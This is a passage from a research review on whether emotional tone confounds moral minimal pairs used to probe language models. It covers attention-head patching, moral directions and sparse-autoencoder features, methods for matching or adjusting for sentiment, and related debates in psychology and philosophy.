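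Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with fashion words such as "pajamas" and "stiletto", and again with transport words. Fashion words had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points over unrelated words, compared with 4.3 for transport words and 3.9 for moral words. The confound was in how the words on each list related to one another, so comparing the words one by one could not have revealed it. For example, "kill" and "die", which were on the original lists, match closely in length, frequency and even meaning.

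The original researchers replied that nobody had randomly assigned people to the three experiments, and that similar effects can have different causes. They doubted that moral words such as "kill" and "just" have enough in common to prime each other, and asked for the missing priming results for moral words, which their critics then supplied. Seeing one word from a category improved recognition of later words from that category more than of other words, by 9 points for fashion, 6 for transport and 5 for morality.

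That resolves the doubt about whether moral words prime each other. It makes priming a plausible explanation for the whole effect, although moral content may still contribute. A more direct test would use control words as closely related to one another as the moral words are.

In brain recordings published in 2020, the electrical response differed between words and non-words after about 200 milliseconds, and between moral and non-moral words about 100 milliseconds later. The researchers suggested that moral content may gain priority after the first stage of perception but before later memory processes. Differences in arousal did not explain the result. But relatedness is a separate confound, and priming between related words could presumably affect the response at that stage too.

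Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic detection of moral information*, measured a brain response that marks the automatic detection of a change. Only immoral stimuli produced an early response, whether or not they were relevant to the task. Automatic detection of unpleasant stimuli would produce the same pattern, so the interpretation depends on how closely the moral and immoral stimuli match in tone.

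Moral minimal pairs can have the same flaw as the word lists. The changed words in the wrong versions might all concern permission ("refused", "forbidden", "unauthorised"), while those in the right versions have no common theme. A researcher can check for this by computing the average embedding similarity among the changed words on each side and comparing the two. A researcher can also adapt Firestone and Scholl's method by writing an equal number of pairs in which one version mentions, say, clothing, and training a probe on them in the same way. If that probe is just as accurate, high accuracy on the moral pairs is no evidence that the model treats morality differently from any other topic.

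## What have controlled moral pairs revealed inside language models?

No published study seems to have measured and matched sentiment within moral pairs, then reported the effect on a probe or a moral direction. Saim and Jiang showed that added emotion changes models' moral ratings, but they examined only the models' answers. Reblitz-Richardson used milder words in the compositional pairs but did not check their sentiment. The best evidence so far comes from a second strategy, which leaves the sentiment gap in the moral pairs and compares them with non-moral pairs that have a similar gap.

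Replacing "comforting a crying child" with "mocking a crying child" makes a phrase both immoral and harsher. Replacing "trimming the hedges" with "hacking the hedges" also makes a phrase harsher, and the gardening gets worse, but nobody is wronged. A part of the model that responds only to harshness should therefore respond about equally to both changes. Suppose the moral difference changes a component's response by *a* and the difference in tone changes it by *b*. The moral pair then changes the response by *a* + *b*, the control pair changes it by its own tone effect *b′*, and subtracting one from the other gives

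$$(a + b) - b' = a + (b - b')$$

This isolates *a* only if the two tone effects are equal, so the control pairs need a sentiment gap of the same size. They also need the same length, grammar and surrounding words, because any other mismatch adds another term.

This strategy lets writers keep natural sentences about serious wrongs, which are hard to match in tone. The drawback is that a null result is ambiguous. If a component responds equally to both kinds of pair, it isn't specific to morality, but it could be responding to tone or to anything good or bad.

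### Moral pairs beside other norms

Liga and colleagues applied this strategy to 14 open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They studied attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads affect a model's answer to a moral prompt, but they could be responding to moral content, to judgments by any standard, or simply to the word "morally" in the prompt. The researchers tested these possibilities with 227 pairs of short phrases.

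| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | Comforting / Mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting / Forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / Avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming / Hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying / Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
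| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The 107 pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence are the main controls. Liga and colleagues call them normative pairs because they involve judging what someone does by a standard other than morality. They use the same sentence templates as the moral pairs, with edits of similar size.

Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing the intended categories. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators picked the intended better version and at least four identified the intended kind of standard. The annotators also rated how much each difference was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. Among the pairs kept, the moral ones averaged 2.8 and the normative ones 0.2. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and main analyses before running any model on the pairs.

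Every prompt began with the same two sentences, which called a sunny day at the beach good and a flat tire bad. This encourages the model to continue with a verdict. The phrase came next, followed by either "is morally" or just "is". The model's score for a phrase is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The model's preference is the score of the better version minus the score of the worse one.

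### What each head contributes

Liga and colleagues measured each head's effect on the score by activation patching, copying its output from the better version of a pair into the run on the worse one. If *e<sub>ih</sub>* is the effect of head *h* on pair *i*, the head's share is

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

where the sum covers all the heads in the model. If a model had three heads with effects of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, their shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%. On a pair with effects twice as large, the shares would be the same. Shares therefore show how the effect is distributed among heads, regardless of how strongly a pair affects the model overall.

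The researchers' first search compared 73 moral pairs with 32 descriptive controls. Its raw effects misleadingly suggested that most attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B specialise in morality. The average head's effect was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs as on the controls, and 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs.

But the controls described topics such as the weather in Paris, ended in phrases such as "is typically", and used different answer words, such as "warm" and "cold". When Liga and colleagues compared the moral pairs with 81 normative pairs that also ended in "is morally" and shared their answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03. The normative pairs had a ratio of 2.17 to the old controls, so the same reasoning would have made most heads look specialised in etiquette or prudence. This comparison covers only one model. It also changes the ending,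 the answer words and the content at once, so it doesn't show which of them inflated the original ratio.

### The same heads for every standard

For each model, the researchers selected the ten heads whose effects had differed most between the original moral pairs and the controls. If any heads were specific to morality, these were good candidates. On the new pairs, the selected heads together had four to five times the share of ten random heads, even without the word "morally". The table compares the selected heads' average share between kinds of pair, combined over the models. A ratio of 1 means the shares are equal.

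| Comparison | Ending in "is morally" | Ending in "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral to normative | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Normative to descriptive, about a thing | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Normative to descriptive, about a person | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The 97.5% intervals for the moral-to-normative ratios run from 0.92 to 1.07 with "morally" and from 0.84 to 0.96 without it. Both lie inside the preset margin of 0.8 to 1.25, which is evidence of equivalence. This evidence is stronger for the average over models than for individual models, where the interval lay wholly inside the margin for eight of the 14 with "morally" and five without it. Dropping the two opening sentences but keeping "morally" raised the combined ratio to 1.12, still inside the margin.

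The first search might have picked the wrong heads, so Liga and colleagues also chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads had a moral-to-normative ratio of 1.04. Heads chosen the same way on normative pairs favoured normative pairs by a ratio of 1.01, so the heads chosen on moral pairs favoured their own category only slightly more. Without "morally", the heads chosen on moral pairs did not favour moral pairs (0.99), while those chosen on normative pairs favoured normative pairs by 1.12.

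The pairs about a person are the most relevant to emotional tone. The 40 original descriptive pairs are all about things, such as harvests, so the larger share on normative pairs might have come from the judgment of conduct or just from a person's presence. The researchers therefore wrote pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to someone, such as "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair". Three language models checked these pairs, and 58 passed.

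When the prompt ended in "is", the ten heads had the same share on these pairs as on normative ones. Losing a raffle isn't wrong, so the heads evidently respond to good and bad fortune as well as conduct. When the prompt ended in "is morally", their share on the pairs about a person was about halfway between their shares on the normative pairs and the pairs about things. A researcher who tested only moral pairs could easily have mistaken this general response for moral judgment.

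### Removing the heads

Patching shows that a head can change an answer, but not that the model depends on that head. To test for dependence, Liga and colleagues replaced the outputs of the ten heads with their averages over all prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, the median model lost 23% of its preference on moral pairs and 28% on normative pairs. Without the word, the median losses were 18% and 21%. Removing ten random heads reduced the preference by about 1% on average.

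The researchers then tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half labelled acceptable and half unacceptable. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in average score between the two halves by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. The models still ranked most scenarios correctly. With the prompt containing "morally", the chance that an acceptable scenario outscored an unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86.

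This shows that the heads matter for sentences the researchers didn't write. It doesn't show whether the heads are specific to morality, because every scenario calls for a moral judgment. It also doesn't separate morality from tone. For example, the narrator trains an enormous dog to shake hands in one acceptable scenario and smothers a crying baby in an unacceptable one.

The heads may also help produce words such as "good" and "wrong". When the models chose between the two versions of a pair by answering "A" or "B", removing the heads reduced the median model's preference on moral pairs by 24%, compared with 5% for random heads. But the reduction was larger than for all 20 random sets of heads in only six of the 14 models.

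### A direction for good and bad

Liga and colleagues also computed difference-of-means directions for each type of pair, using last-token activations three quarters of the way through each model. The moral and normative directions had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.94, depending on the model. The descriptive direction was nearly as close, at 0.62 to 0.88. Adding a direction of this kind to the activations raised the scores of moral, normative and descriptive phrases alike in all 14 models.

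So a direction computed from moral pairs like these is largely a direction for good and bad in general. Some of the similarity probably comes from the prompts. The activations are read at the last token, just before the answer, and by that depth they may already contain the verdict. The verdict "good" fits both comforting a child and a harvest after steady rain. Reading the activations at an earlier token, or in a text that doesn't ask for a verdict, would reduce this overlap.

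### Features that follow the word "morally"

The same study used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features. In an initial search, each of 14 autoencoders had between 37 and 222 features that distinguished moral pairs from neutral ones. Most of the neutral prompts ended in "is typically", so Liga and colleagues swapped the endings in Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows the average activation of 91 apparently moral features.

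| Content | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The new pairs confirmed in all 14 autoencoders that changing the last word affected the features' activation much more than changing the content did. With "morally" at the end, the features' activation on descriptive phrases was 70 to 99% of their activation on moral phrases. Without it, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its previous level.

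Further prompts helped show what the features detect. In the ten autoencoders trained on deeper layers, ending the prompt in "ethically" produced a median of 79% of the activation that "morally" did, and "socially" produced 50%. Starting the prompt with "Morally speaking" and ending it in "is" produced only 18%, about the same as leaving out the moral word (16%). The features therefore respond mainly to the last word, where the researchers read the activations.

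These results don't show that the models lack moral features, because the autoencoders could easily have missed a feature that responds to the moral edit. They reproduced each activation fairly well but captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 autoencoders reconstructed that difference less accurately than if they had assumed it was zero.

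### Models still represent which standard applies

Although the same heads affect every kind of verdict, the models can usually identify which standard applies. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences and then a phrase ending in "is a matter of". Each model gave the highest probability to a word for the annotators' standard, such as "morality" or "manners", in 81 to 92% of cases. Guessing among the five standards would be correct 20% of the time.

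Moral pairs also differ from the others in topic, so the researchers wrote "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequence. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter because it endangers someone else, while driving off without fastening your own is mainly imprudent. In about 90% of 35 cases, a classifier trained on the main pairs gave the higher moral score to the twin that affects other people. The models' activations therefore distinguish harm to others from the same harm to oneself, even when the wording is nearly identical.

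This information has a small effect on the verdict. In the eight models with up to about three billion parameters, the researchers identified a direction linked to words for morality rather than other standards. When the prompt ended in "is", removing this direction or replacing it with another standard's direction weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. The preference on other pairs weakened less or not at all. The researchers derived the direction from individual words, not from the pairs, so the result can't come from choosing a direction that happened to fit those pairs.

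### What the study can say about tone

The annotators did not rate tone, so the sentiment gaps in the normative pairs may differ from those in the moral pairs in size and sometimes in direction. The better choice sounds warmer when "greeting" is paired with "avoiding" or "comforting" with "mocking". But "trusting" sounds warmer than "verifying", even though it is the worse choice before citing a surprising statistic.

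Two checks reduce the concern that one kind of pair has a stronger contrast. When the researchers compared moral and normative pairs on which the model's preference was equally strong, the ratio was 0.97 with "morally" and 0.88 without it. When they compared pairs whose worse versions annotators had rated equally bad, the ratio was 0.99 with the word and 0.90 without it. But neither preference strength nor rated badness measures tone, since a very wrong act can be described calmly.

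The study shows that the ten heads are not specific to morality, but not whether they respond to norms, to pleasant and unpleasant wording, or to good and bad outcomes. Heads that responded only to sentiment could also have a moral-to-normative ratio close to 1, because shares remove differences in overall effect size. The raffle pairs count against norms alone as the explanation, but they can't separate wording from outcome, because winning and losing differ in both.

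In one side analysis, the researchers did adjust for negative words. In the later layers of several models, the emerging score for the better version of a pair dips before it recovers. In the larger models, when the prompt ended in "is", the dip was about two to four times as deep for moral pairs as for normative ones. But even the better version of a moral pair often names a harm, such as stealing medicine for a dying child. Adjusting for the most negative word in each phrase removed about half of the difference, and in most models the rest was indistinguishable from zero. Negative vocabulary can therefore partly explain a pattern that appears to be moral.

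The study's most closely sentiment-matched set has 73 pairs, 37 of them moral, whose versions differ only in a number or a word with no sentiment of its own, such as "with" and "without". The researchers used the main pairs to select a few hundred neurons that respond differently to moral and normative contrasts, and replaced those neurons' activity with its average. In Llama-3.2-1B, this weakened the preference on the 37 moral pairs by 6% and strengthened it on the normative ones by 1%. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the changes were −3% and +2%. The other 12 models had no comparable drop specific to moral pairs.

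In two models, a small moral contribution doesn't depend on a loaded word in the edit. But the events still differ in pleasantness, because leaving something out can cause the harm. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same neurons mattered almost as much on the twins when people endangered only themselves (5.4%) as when they endangered others (5.9%). The neurons seem to respond more to the kind of situation, such as a dangerous drive, than to its moral status.

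The labels of the 73 pairs are less certain than those of the main set, because three language models, rather than people, checked them. On the main set, those models together would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that the annotators rejected. Liga and colleagues released the pairs but didn't report a moral direction computed from them. Comparing such a direction with one from pairs like "comforting" and "mocking" would be a simple first test of how much the loaded words matter.

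### What six moral directions have in common

Other work compares moral directions with each other. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compares five moral directions and adds a social norms direction, which controls for norms but not tone. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* tests a broader set of controls. Its moral directions are the weights of the six foundation probes, which separate moral sentences from their neutral partners.

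In layer 7 of OLMo-2 1B, these directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. Random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space would average about zero, so the foundations are mostly distinct but share a modest common component. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic to test whether any six concepts would share such a component.

| Directions | Neutral sentences | Mean cosine |
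|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations | A separate partner for each sentence | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts | A separate partner for each sentence | 0.013 |
| Six non-moral concepts | One pool of 40 for all concepts | 0.53 |

The non-moral probes all reached 100% accuracy in at least one layer, so their low similarity isn't due to probes that failed to learn. The third row shows how much the choice of neutral texts matters. Let *c<sub>i</sub>* be the average activation for concept *i*, and *n* the average for one neutral pool. A difference of means gives the directions *c<sub>i</sub>* − *n*. If all these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the similarity between the directions for two concepts *i* and *j* is

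$$\frac{(c_i - n)\cdot(c_j - n)}{\lVert c_i - n\rVert\,\lVert c_j - n\rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

Subtracting the same *n* from both concepts makes their directions similar, even though the concepts have nothing in common. The measured 0.53 is close to this value, although it comes from probe weights rather than differences of means. Giving each concept its own neutral sentences removes the shared *n*.

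The same problem weakens a replication with 30 scenarios from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a published set of short descriptions of moral violations. The average similarity among the six new directions ranged from 0.42 to 0.62 across the layers of OLMo-2 7B. The paper attributes these high values to having only five scenarios per foundation, but it also compared all the scenarios with one neutral baseline, which alone could produce values of this size. For any one foundation, the directions from the vignettes and the original pairs had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21. This is more than chance would predict, but low enough to show that each direction depends heavily on the texts used to compute it.

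The original directions transfer better when they are used to compare the two texts in a pair than when they are used to classify each text separately. As ordinary classifiers, the probes scored only 61.3% on short stories about moral dilemmas in the smaller model and 54.0% in OLMo-2 7B. Yet their directions gave the moral text a higher score than its neutral partner in more than 90% of pairs. The change of register shifted the scores of both texts, so the original cut-off no longer worked.

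Neither set of controls shows whether the common component in the moral directions is moral or emotional. The six non-moral concepts are largely unrelated, and only sentiment concerns emotion, whereas the moral foundations all involve people doing things that provoke approval or outrage. Low similarity among unrelated concepts rules out the method as the source of the common component, but any group of related, emotionally charged topics might also have a component in common. Firestone and Scholl made a similar objection to the moral pop-out experiments.

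Reblitz-Richardson named the missing control, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral partners, but didn't run it. The control could cover six kinds of event, such as illnesses, storms, reunions and lottery wins, with separate neutral sentences for each. Some events should be pleasant and others unpleasant, since the moral sentences describe both good and bad acts. If the directions for the six kinds of event had an average similarity near 0.26, emotional intensity could explain the common component, whereas a similarity near zero would make that explanation much less likely.

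## How far can matching go before the pairs become unnatural?

Matching two texts more tightly leaves fewer pairs and weakens the moral contrast in those that remain. Suppose a writer has 1,000 candidate pairs with exact ratings on nine-point scales. On average, the moral version is rated 3 points higher in morality and 2 points higher in pleasantness than the immoral one. Both gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they correlate at 0.8 across pairs because the worst acts also tend to be the most unpleasant. The table shows what is left when the writer keeps only pairs with a pleasantness gap below a given limit.

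| Largest sentiment gap allowed | Pairs left | Average sentiment gap | Average moral gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 points | 500 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 point | 157 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 points | 61 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 points | 28 | 0.04 | 1.4 |

The moral gap shrinks because pairs with little difference in tone are mostly about mild wrongs. The last step discards more than half of the remaining pairs to reduce the average sentiment gap by about a tenth of a point. With real ratings the reduction would be smaller, because the measured gap in a single pair can easily be off by half a point, even with 20 raters per text.

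Writers can keep more pairs by rewriting them, but the wording gets worse. The 200 compositional pairs went through about five rounds of rewriting, and Reblitz-Richardson says two of the requirements are "in genuine tension". When a verdict depends on several words in combination, changing it naturally means changing several words, but the two sentences must share at least 60% of their content words, which allows only one or two changes.

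Matching can make sentences unnatural, as in "He kept the secret about the surprise to keep his sister hurt today". People don't say "keep someone hurt" the way they say "keep someone safe", and a writer with more freedom would have put "to hurt his sister". The word "today" adds nothing to the meaning, but it raises the share of common content words from five in six to six in seven, though the pair would have passed without it. In another pair, a woman offers her warm coat to a "bored heir" waiting in the rain, which is grammatical but hard to imagine.

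In the pair about the sister, the phrase is odd only in the immoral version, because "to keep his sister safe" is ordinary. If this happens in many pairs, a probe can use awkwardness as a sign of wrongdoing, and strict word matching will have created a new confound. The dataset's rules ban the harshest words but set no limit on the sentiment gap within a pair, so adding one would restrict the writer further.

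The moral contrast also seems to be harder to detect in these pairs. After OLMo-2 1B had trained for 36,000 steps, probes averaged 96% accuracy across layers on pairs with a single loaded word and 77% on the compositional pairs. Reblitz-Richardson also added random noise to the activations until accuracy fell below 60%. With each layer's activations scaled to the same size, the probes withstood an average noise level of 15.0 on the loaded pairs and 5.9 on the compositional pairs.

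A weaker moral contrast is only one possible explanation. Probes for grammatical errors, which have nothing to do with morality, also levelled off at 0.77. The probes averaged activations over all the tokens in a sentence, which may blur any difference that depends on how words combine. A probe that starts at 0.77 also needs a smaller drop to reach 0.60 than one that starts higher.

### When to stop tightening

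A researcher can first choose the conditions the pairs must meet, then tighten the sentiment limit in steps and use the tightest limit at which the pairs still meet all of them. The values below are suggestions for nine-point scales, not established standards.

- **Naturalness.** In people's ratings, each side of the set averages no more than half a point below ordinary sentences on the same subjects, and the two sides pass an equivalence test against each other.
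- **Perplexity gap.** The researcher subtracts the logarithm of the right version's perplexity from that of the wrong version. The average difference lies between −0.1 and +0.1, so neither side's perplexity is typically more than about 10% higher.
- **Moral gap.** At least half of the original gap remains.
- **Sentiment gap.** The 90% interval for the average gap lies within half a point of zero.
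- **Number of pairs.** Enough pairs remain for the planned analysis, say 50.

In the example above, a limit of 1 point fails because the interval for the sentiment gap runs from 0.44 to 0.55. A limit of 0.25 leaves only 28 pairs and less than half of the moral gap. A limit of 0.5 passes if the 61 remaining pairs still sound natural.

Naturalness ratings and perplexity can disagree, which is a reason to use both. Wrong acts may be rarer in ordinary text than right ones, so even a well-written description of a wrong act can have high perplexity. In that case the researcher can keep the pair and record the difference in perplexity. A padding word such as "today" may raise perplexity only slightly even though readers find it pointless.

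For some subjects, no limit will satisfy all the conditions. This is most likely with helping and hurting, because even the least pleasant acts of care that Shirai and Watanabe collected were far more pleasant than any act of harm. The researcher then has to accept a sentiment gap and deal with it another way, or reconsider whether to remove it at all.

### Is sentiment a confound or part of moral judgment?

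Matching treats tone as separate from morality and only happening to accompany it. Whether this is correct depends on why accounts of wrongdoing are unpleasant. At least three causal relationships are possible, and more than one may hold at once.

| Relationship | Example | What matching does |
|---|---|---|
| Harm makes an act both wrong and unpleasant to read about | A punch injures someone | Removes the unpleasantness, but excludes most wrongs that consist in visible harm |
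| Unpleasantness is part of how people judge an act wrong | A reader recoils from the punch and condemns it partly for that reason | Removes part of what the researcher wants to find |
| Judging an act wrong makes it unpleasant | A reader learns that the seller had only borrowed the bicycle, and dislikes the sale | Forces the writer to add something pleasant to the wrong version, which then becomes a cue |

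When a difference in sentiment comes only from the wording, it is a confound, and matching the wording has no downside. Matching the events is harder, because two events can hardly be equally pleasant if only one injures somebody. The pairs that can be matched this way will mostly be about ownership, consent and promises, so a direction computed from them may not distinguish moral from immoral text about violence.

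In the second case, even a perfect set of pairs captures only part of the moral difference. Suppose the facts of a case contribute 2 points to how wrong it seems and the reader's unpleasant feeling contributes 1. If both texts in a pair produce equal feelings, they differ by only 2 of the 3 points. The resulting direction would represent the part of moral judgment that doesn't depend on feeling, so calling it "the moral direction" would be misleading.

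Philosophers have argued about the second possibility since the 18th century. Sentimentalists hold that emotions have a leading role in morality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) distinguishes several versions of this view. Explanatory sentimentalists believe that emotions fundamentally explain people's moral thoughts. Judgment sentimentalists go further and hold that a moral judgment at least partly consists of an emotional or similar response, or is a judgment about such responses.

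David Hume thought that moral approval comes from a special kind of pleasure, which people feel when they consider someone's character without regard to their own interests. He also noticed that people approve of an honest and generous person who is in prison and can't help anyone. This pleasure therefore doesn't depend on a happy outcome, so the two texts in a pair could describe equally pleasant events and still differ in how much of it they evoke.

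In the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's modern version, most moral judgments result from quick gut reactions, and reasoning mainly justifies them afterwards. His evidence includes experiments in which changing people's feelings changed their moral judgments. But people don't think everything they dislike is wrong, so a general feeling of like or dislike can't fully explain moral judgment.

In a 2018 rationalist reply, the philosopher Joshua May pointed out that emotions unrelated to the act, such as disgust at a foul smell, have only minor effects on moral judgment. Judgments respond to features such as whether the person acted intentionally, which suggests that people infer the verdict from general principles, often unconsciously. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, finds no compelling evidence that emotions are necessary or sufficient for moral judgment.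 Eggers argues that even if they were both, it would not follow that moral judgments consist of emotions.

Sentimentalists can answer that they rely less on evidence from unrelated emotions than on the fact that people condemn the kinds of acts that make them angry or upset anyway. This would be a coincidence if reason alone produced the verdict. They can also accept that people first work out the facts by reasoning, as long as an emotion then turns those facts into a moral judgment.

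For writers of moral pairs, the two sides differ only over feelings that the act itself arouses. A sentimentalist would object to matching those, but not to matching the tone of the wording, the music in the café or the weather. Like the foul smell, these have nothing to do with the act, so matching them removes little or nothing that matters morally on either view.

A language model may represent wrongness and unpleasantness together without having feelings. It learns from text written by people, and if their condemnation is partly emotional, it may learn the combination from that text. But it could also learn the combination if harm simply made acts both wrong and unpleasant, so finding the two together in a model doesn't show whether people's condemnation is partly emotional.

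### Can a neutral description replace "cruel"?

Banning emotive words raises a related problem, because some of them, such as "cruel", "selfish" and "rude", describe an act as well as evaluate it. Philosophers call these words thick, and they call words such as "wrong" and "bad" thin because they do little more than evaluate an act. If the two parts of a thick word can be separated, a writer can drop the evaluation and keep the description. For example, if "rude" means "bad for causing offence by showing a lack of respect", the writer could report only the disrespect and the offence.

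John McDowell's argument against such separation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* presents it, runs as follows:

1. If a neutral description covered exactly the same acts as a thick word, an outsider could learn which acts the word applies to without understanding its evaluative point.
2. An outsider can't do this. For instance, someone who can't even imagine the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" couldn't reliably predict what its users will call lewd next.
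3. So no neutral description covers exactly the same acts.

Many philosophers take this conclusion to show that thick words fuse description and evaluation. Roberts (2011) sets out to clarify this view in *Shapelessness and the Thick*. Critics commonly accept the conclusion but deny that it proves fusion. "Selfish" could mean "bad because of some particular way of putting oneself first", without specifying which ways count. The evaluation would then be a separate part of the meaning, but an outsider would need to understand it to know where the word applies.

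The debate also lacked data on ordinary usage until Willemsen and Reuter presented what they call the first empirical study of the question, *Separability and the Effect of Valence. An Empirical Study of Thick Concepts*.

McDowell's argument does not rule out describing a single act neutrally, and a pair requires only that, not a neutral definition of cruelty. For example, "He left the dog outside all night in the frost" describes a cruel act without the word "cruel". The argument does matter for the set as a whole, because if acts of cruelty have nothing in common that neutral language can express, no list of neutral templates will cover all of them. A writer who works from such a list will then leave out some kinds of cruelty without noticing. Asking several people to describe acts they consider cruel, and only then removing the emotive words, would reduce this risk.

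### Moral judgment beyond negative feeling

An experiment suggests that unpleasantness accounts for only part of a quick moral reaction. Cameron, Payne and colleagues (2016), in *Implicit moral evaluations*, showed 100 students pairs of words in quick succession. The students had half a second to decide whether the second word named something morally wrong, and had to ignore the first. The first word was a wrong act such as "theft", something bad but not immoral such as "rabies", or something neutral such as "baking". The words for wrong acts and the words for merely bad things had similar published ratings for valence (1.86 and 1.73 on a nine-point scale) and arousal (6.45 and 7.05).

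When the second word was neutral, the students mistakenly called it wrong 41% of the time after a wrong act, 37% after a merely bad word and 33% after a neutral one. Cameron and colleagues explained these errors with a model of three processes. With probability *I*, a student judges the second word correctly. Otherwise, with probability *U*, the first word determines the answer. If neither happens, the student guesses "wrong" with probability *B*. The probability of calling a neutral word wrong after a wrong act is then

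$$(1-I)\,U + (1-I)(1-U)\,B$$

The best fit had *I* = 0.38 and *B* = 0.55, with *U* = 0.21 after wrong acts and 0.12 after merely bad words. These values give error rates of 40% and 37%, close to the observed ones. Merely bad words had more than half the influence of wrong acts, so the rest of the wrong acts' influence presumably came from something besides negative feeling.

The imperfect match strengthens this conclusion, because the merely bad words were slightly more negative and clearly more arousing than the wrong acts, so emotion alone should have given them more influence. The wrong acts also had less influence on students with stronger psychopathic tendencies, while the merely bad words showed no such drop. Word association is still a possible explanation, as in the moral pop-out dispute, because "theft" is closer in meaning to "morally wrong" than "rabies" is.

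Other results from the same experiment show how hard the two are to separate. When the second word was bad but not immoral, the students called it morally wrong in 52 to 58% of trials, far more often than they did for neutral words. The model didn't fit the data until Cameron and colleagues left these trials out. They also regard emotion as part of implicit moral evaluation rather than a mere confound. In their view, such an evaluation combines negative feeling with knowledge of moral rules, and differs from other evaluations only in degree.

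If this is right, matched pairs isolate the contribution of moral knowledge, which unmatched pairs mix with the contribution of feeling. Computing a direction from each kind of pair and comparing the two would show how much this difference matters in a given model.

### Crossing the factors or adjusting for sentiment

Instead of removing sentiment gaps, a researcher can cross the two factors by combining each verdict with each tone, as in the pairs about the birthday party and the vet. The researcher could also leave the texts as they are and adjust for sentiment with a regression, where *y* is a text's score on a probe or any other measurement:

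$$y = \alpha + \beta \times \text{morality} + \gamma \times \text{sentiment} + \text{error}$$

Here *β* is the effect of morality at a given level of sentiment. If morality and sentiment have a correlation of *r* across the texts, the variance of the estimate of *β* is higher than it would be without any correlation by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

The table shows this effect for a set of 1,000 texts. For the last column, we assume that half the texts are right and half are wrong, and that half are pleasant and half are unpleasant.

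| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Number of uncorrelated texts with equal precision | Pleasant wrongs and unpleasant right acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 750 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 360 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 190 | 50 |
| 0.96 | 12.8 | 78 | 20 |

Shirai and Watanabe found a correlation of 0.96 between the morality and pleasantness of events. At that level, a regression on 1,000 texts relies almost entirely on about 20 of them to separate morality from sentiment. If those 20 are unusual in some other way, or if the effect of sentiment isn't linear, the estimate can be badly wrong even though the regression gives a result for all 1,000.

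Crossing the factors directs writing effort to the rare combinations, where additional texts are most informative. Raising the number of texts in those combinations from 20 to 100, while keeping the total the same, cuts the variance of the estimate to less than a quarter. Regression is more useful for existing collections or for small differences that remain after matching. It may also lose less precision when adjusting for the sentiment of the wording, which writers can vary more freely than the pleasantness of events.

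### Deleting a sentiment direction

The third alternative works on the activations. The researcher computes a sentiment direction *s* of length 1 from other texts and subtracts the part of the moral direction *v* that lies along it:

$$v' = v - (v\cdot s)\,s, \qquad \lVert v'\rVert^2 = (1-c^2)\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

Projecting the other direction out of the moral direction removes a fraction *c*² of its squared length, where *c* is the cosine similarity between the two. That is 9% for a cosine of 0.3, 25% for 0.5 and 64% for 0.8. This calculation can't show whether the removed part was a confound or a component of morality.

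The result also depends heavily on the texts used to compute *s*. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the confounded moral direction was (2, 3), with moral valence first and sentiment second. Deleting a pure sentiment direction, (0, 1), correctly leaves (2, 0). But if the pleasant texts also describe somewhat better conduct, *s* might point along (0.5, 1), and deleting it would leave (0.4, −0.2). Over 98% of the squared length would be gone, and cheerful texts would get lower moral scores along the remaining direction. Accounts of good and bad luck are therefore a safer source for *s* than stories about kind and cruel people.

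A more basic problem is that models don't represent sentiment along a single axis. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of the same events, such as a restaurant announcing a new reservation time clearly or confusingly. GPT-4o wrote each version in four tones, including formal and casual, and for four audiences, including specialists and children. After filtering, 221 of the 300 candidate events had a complete set of texts.

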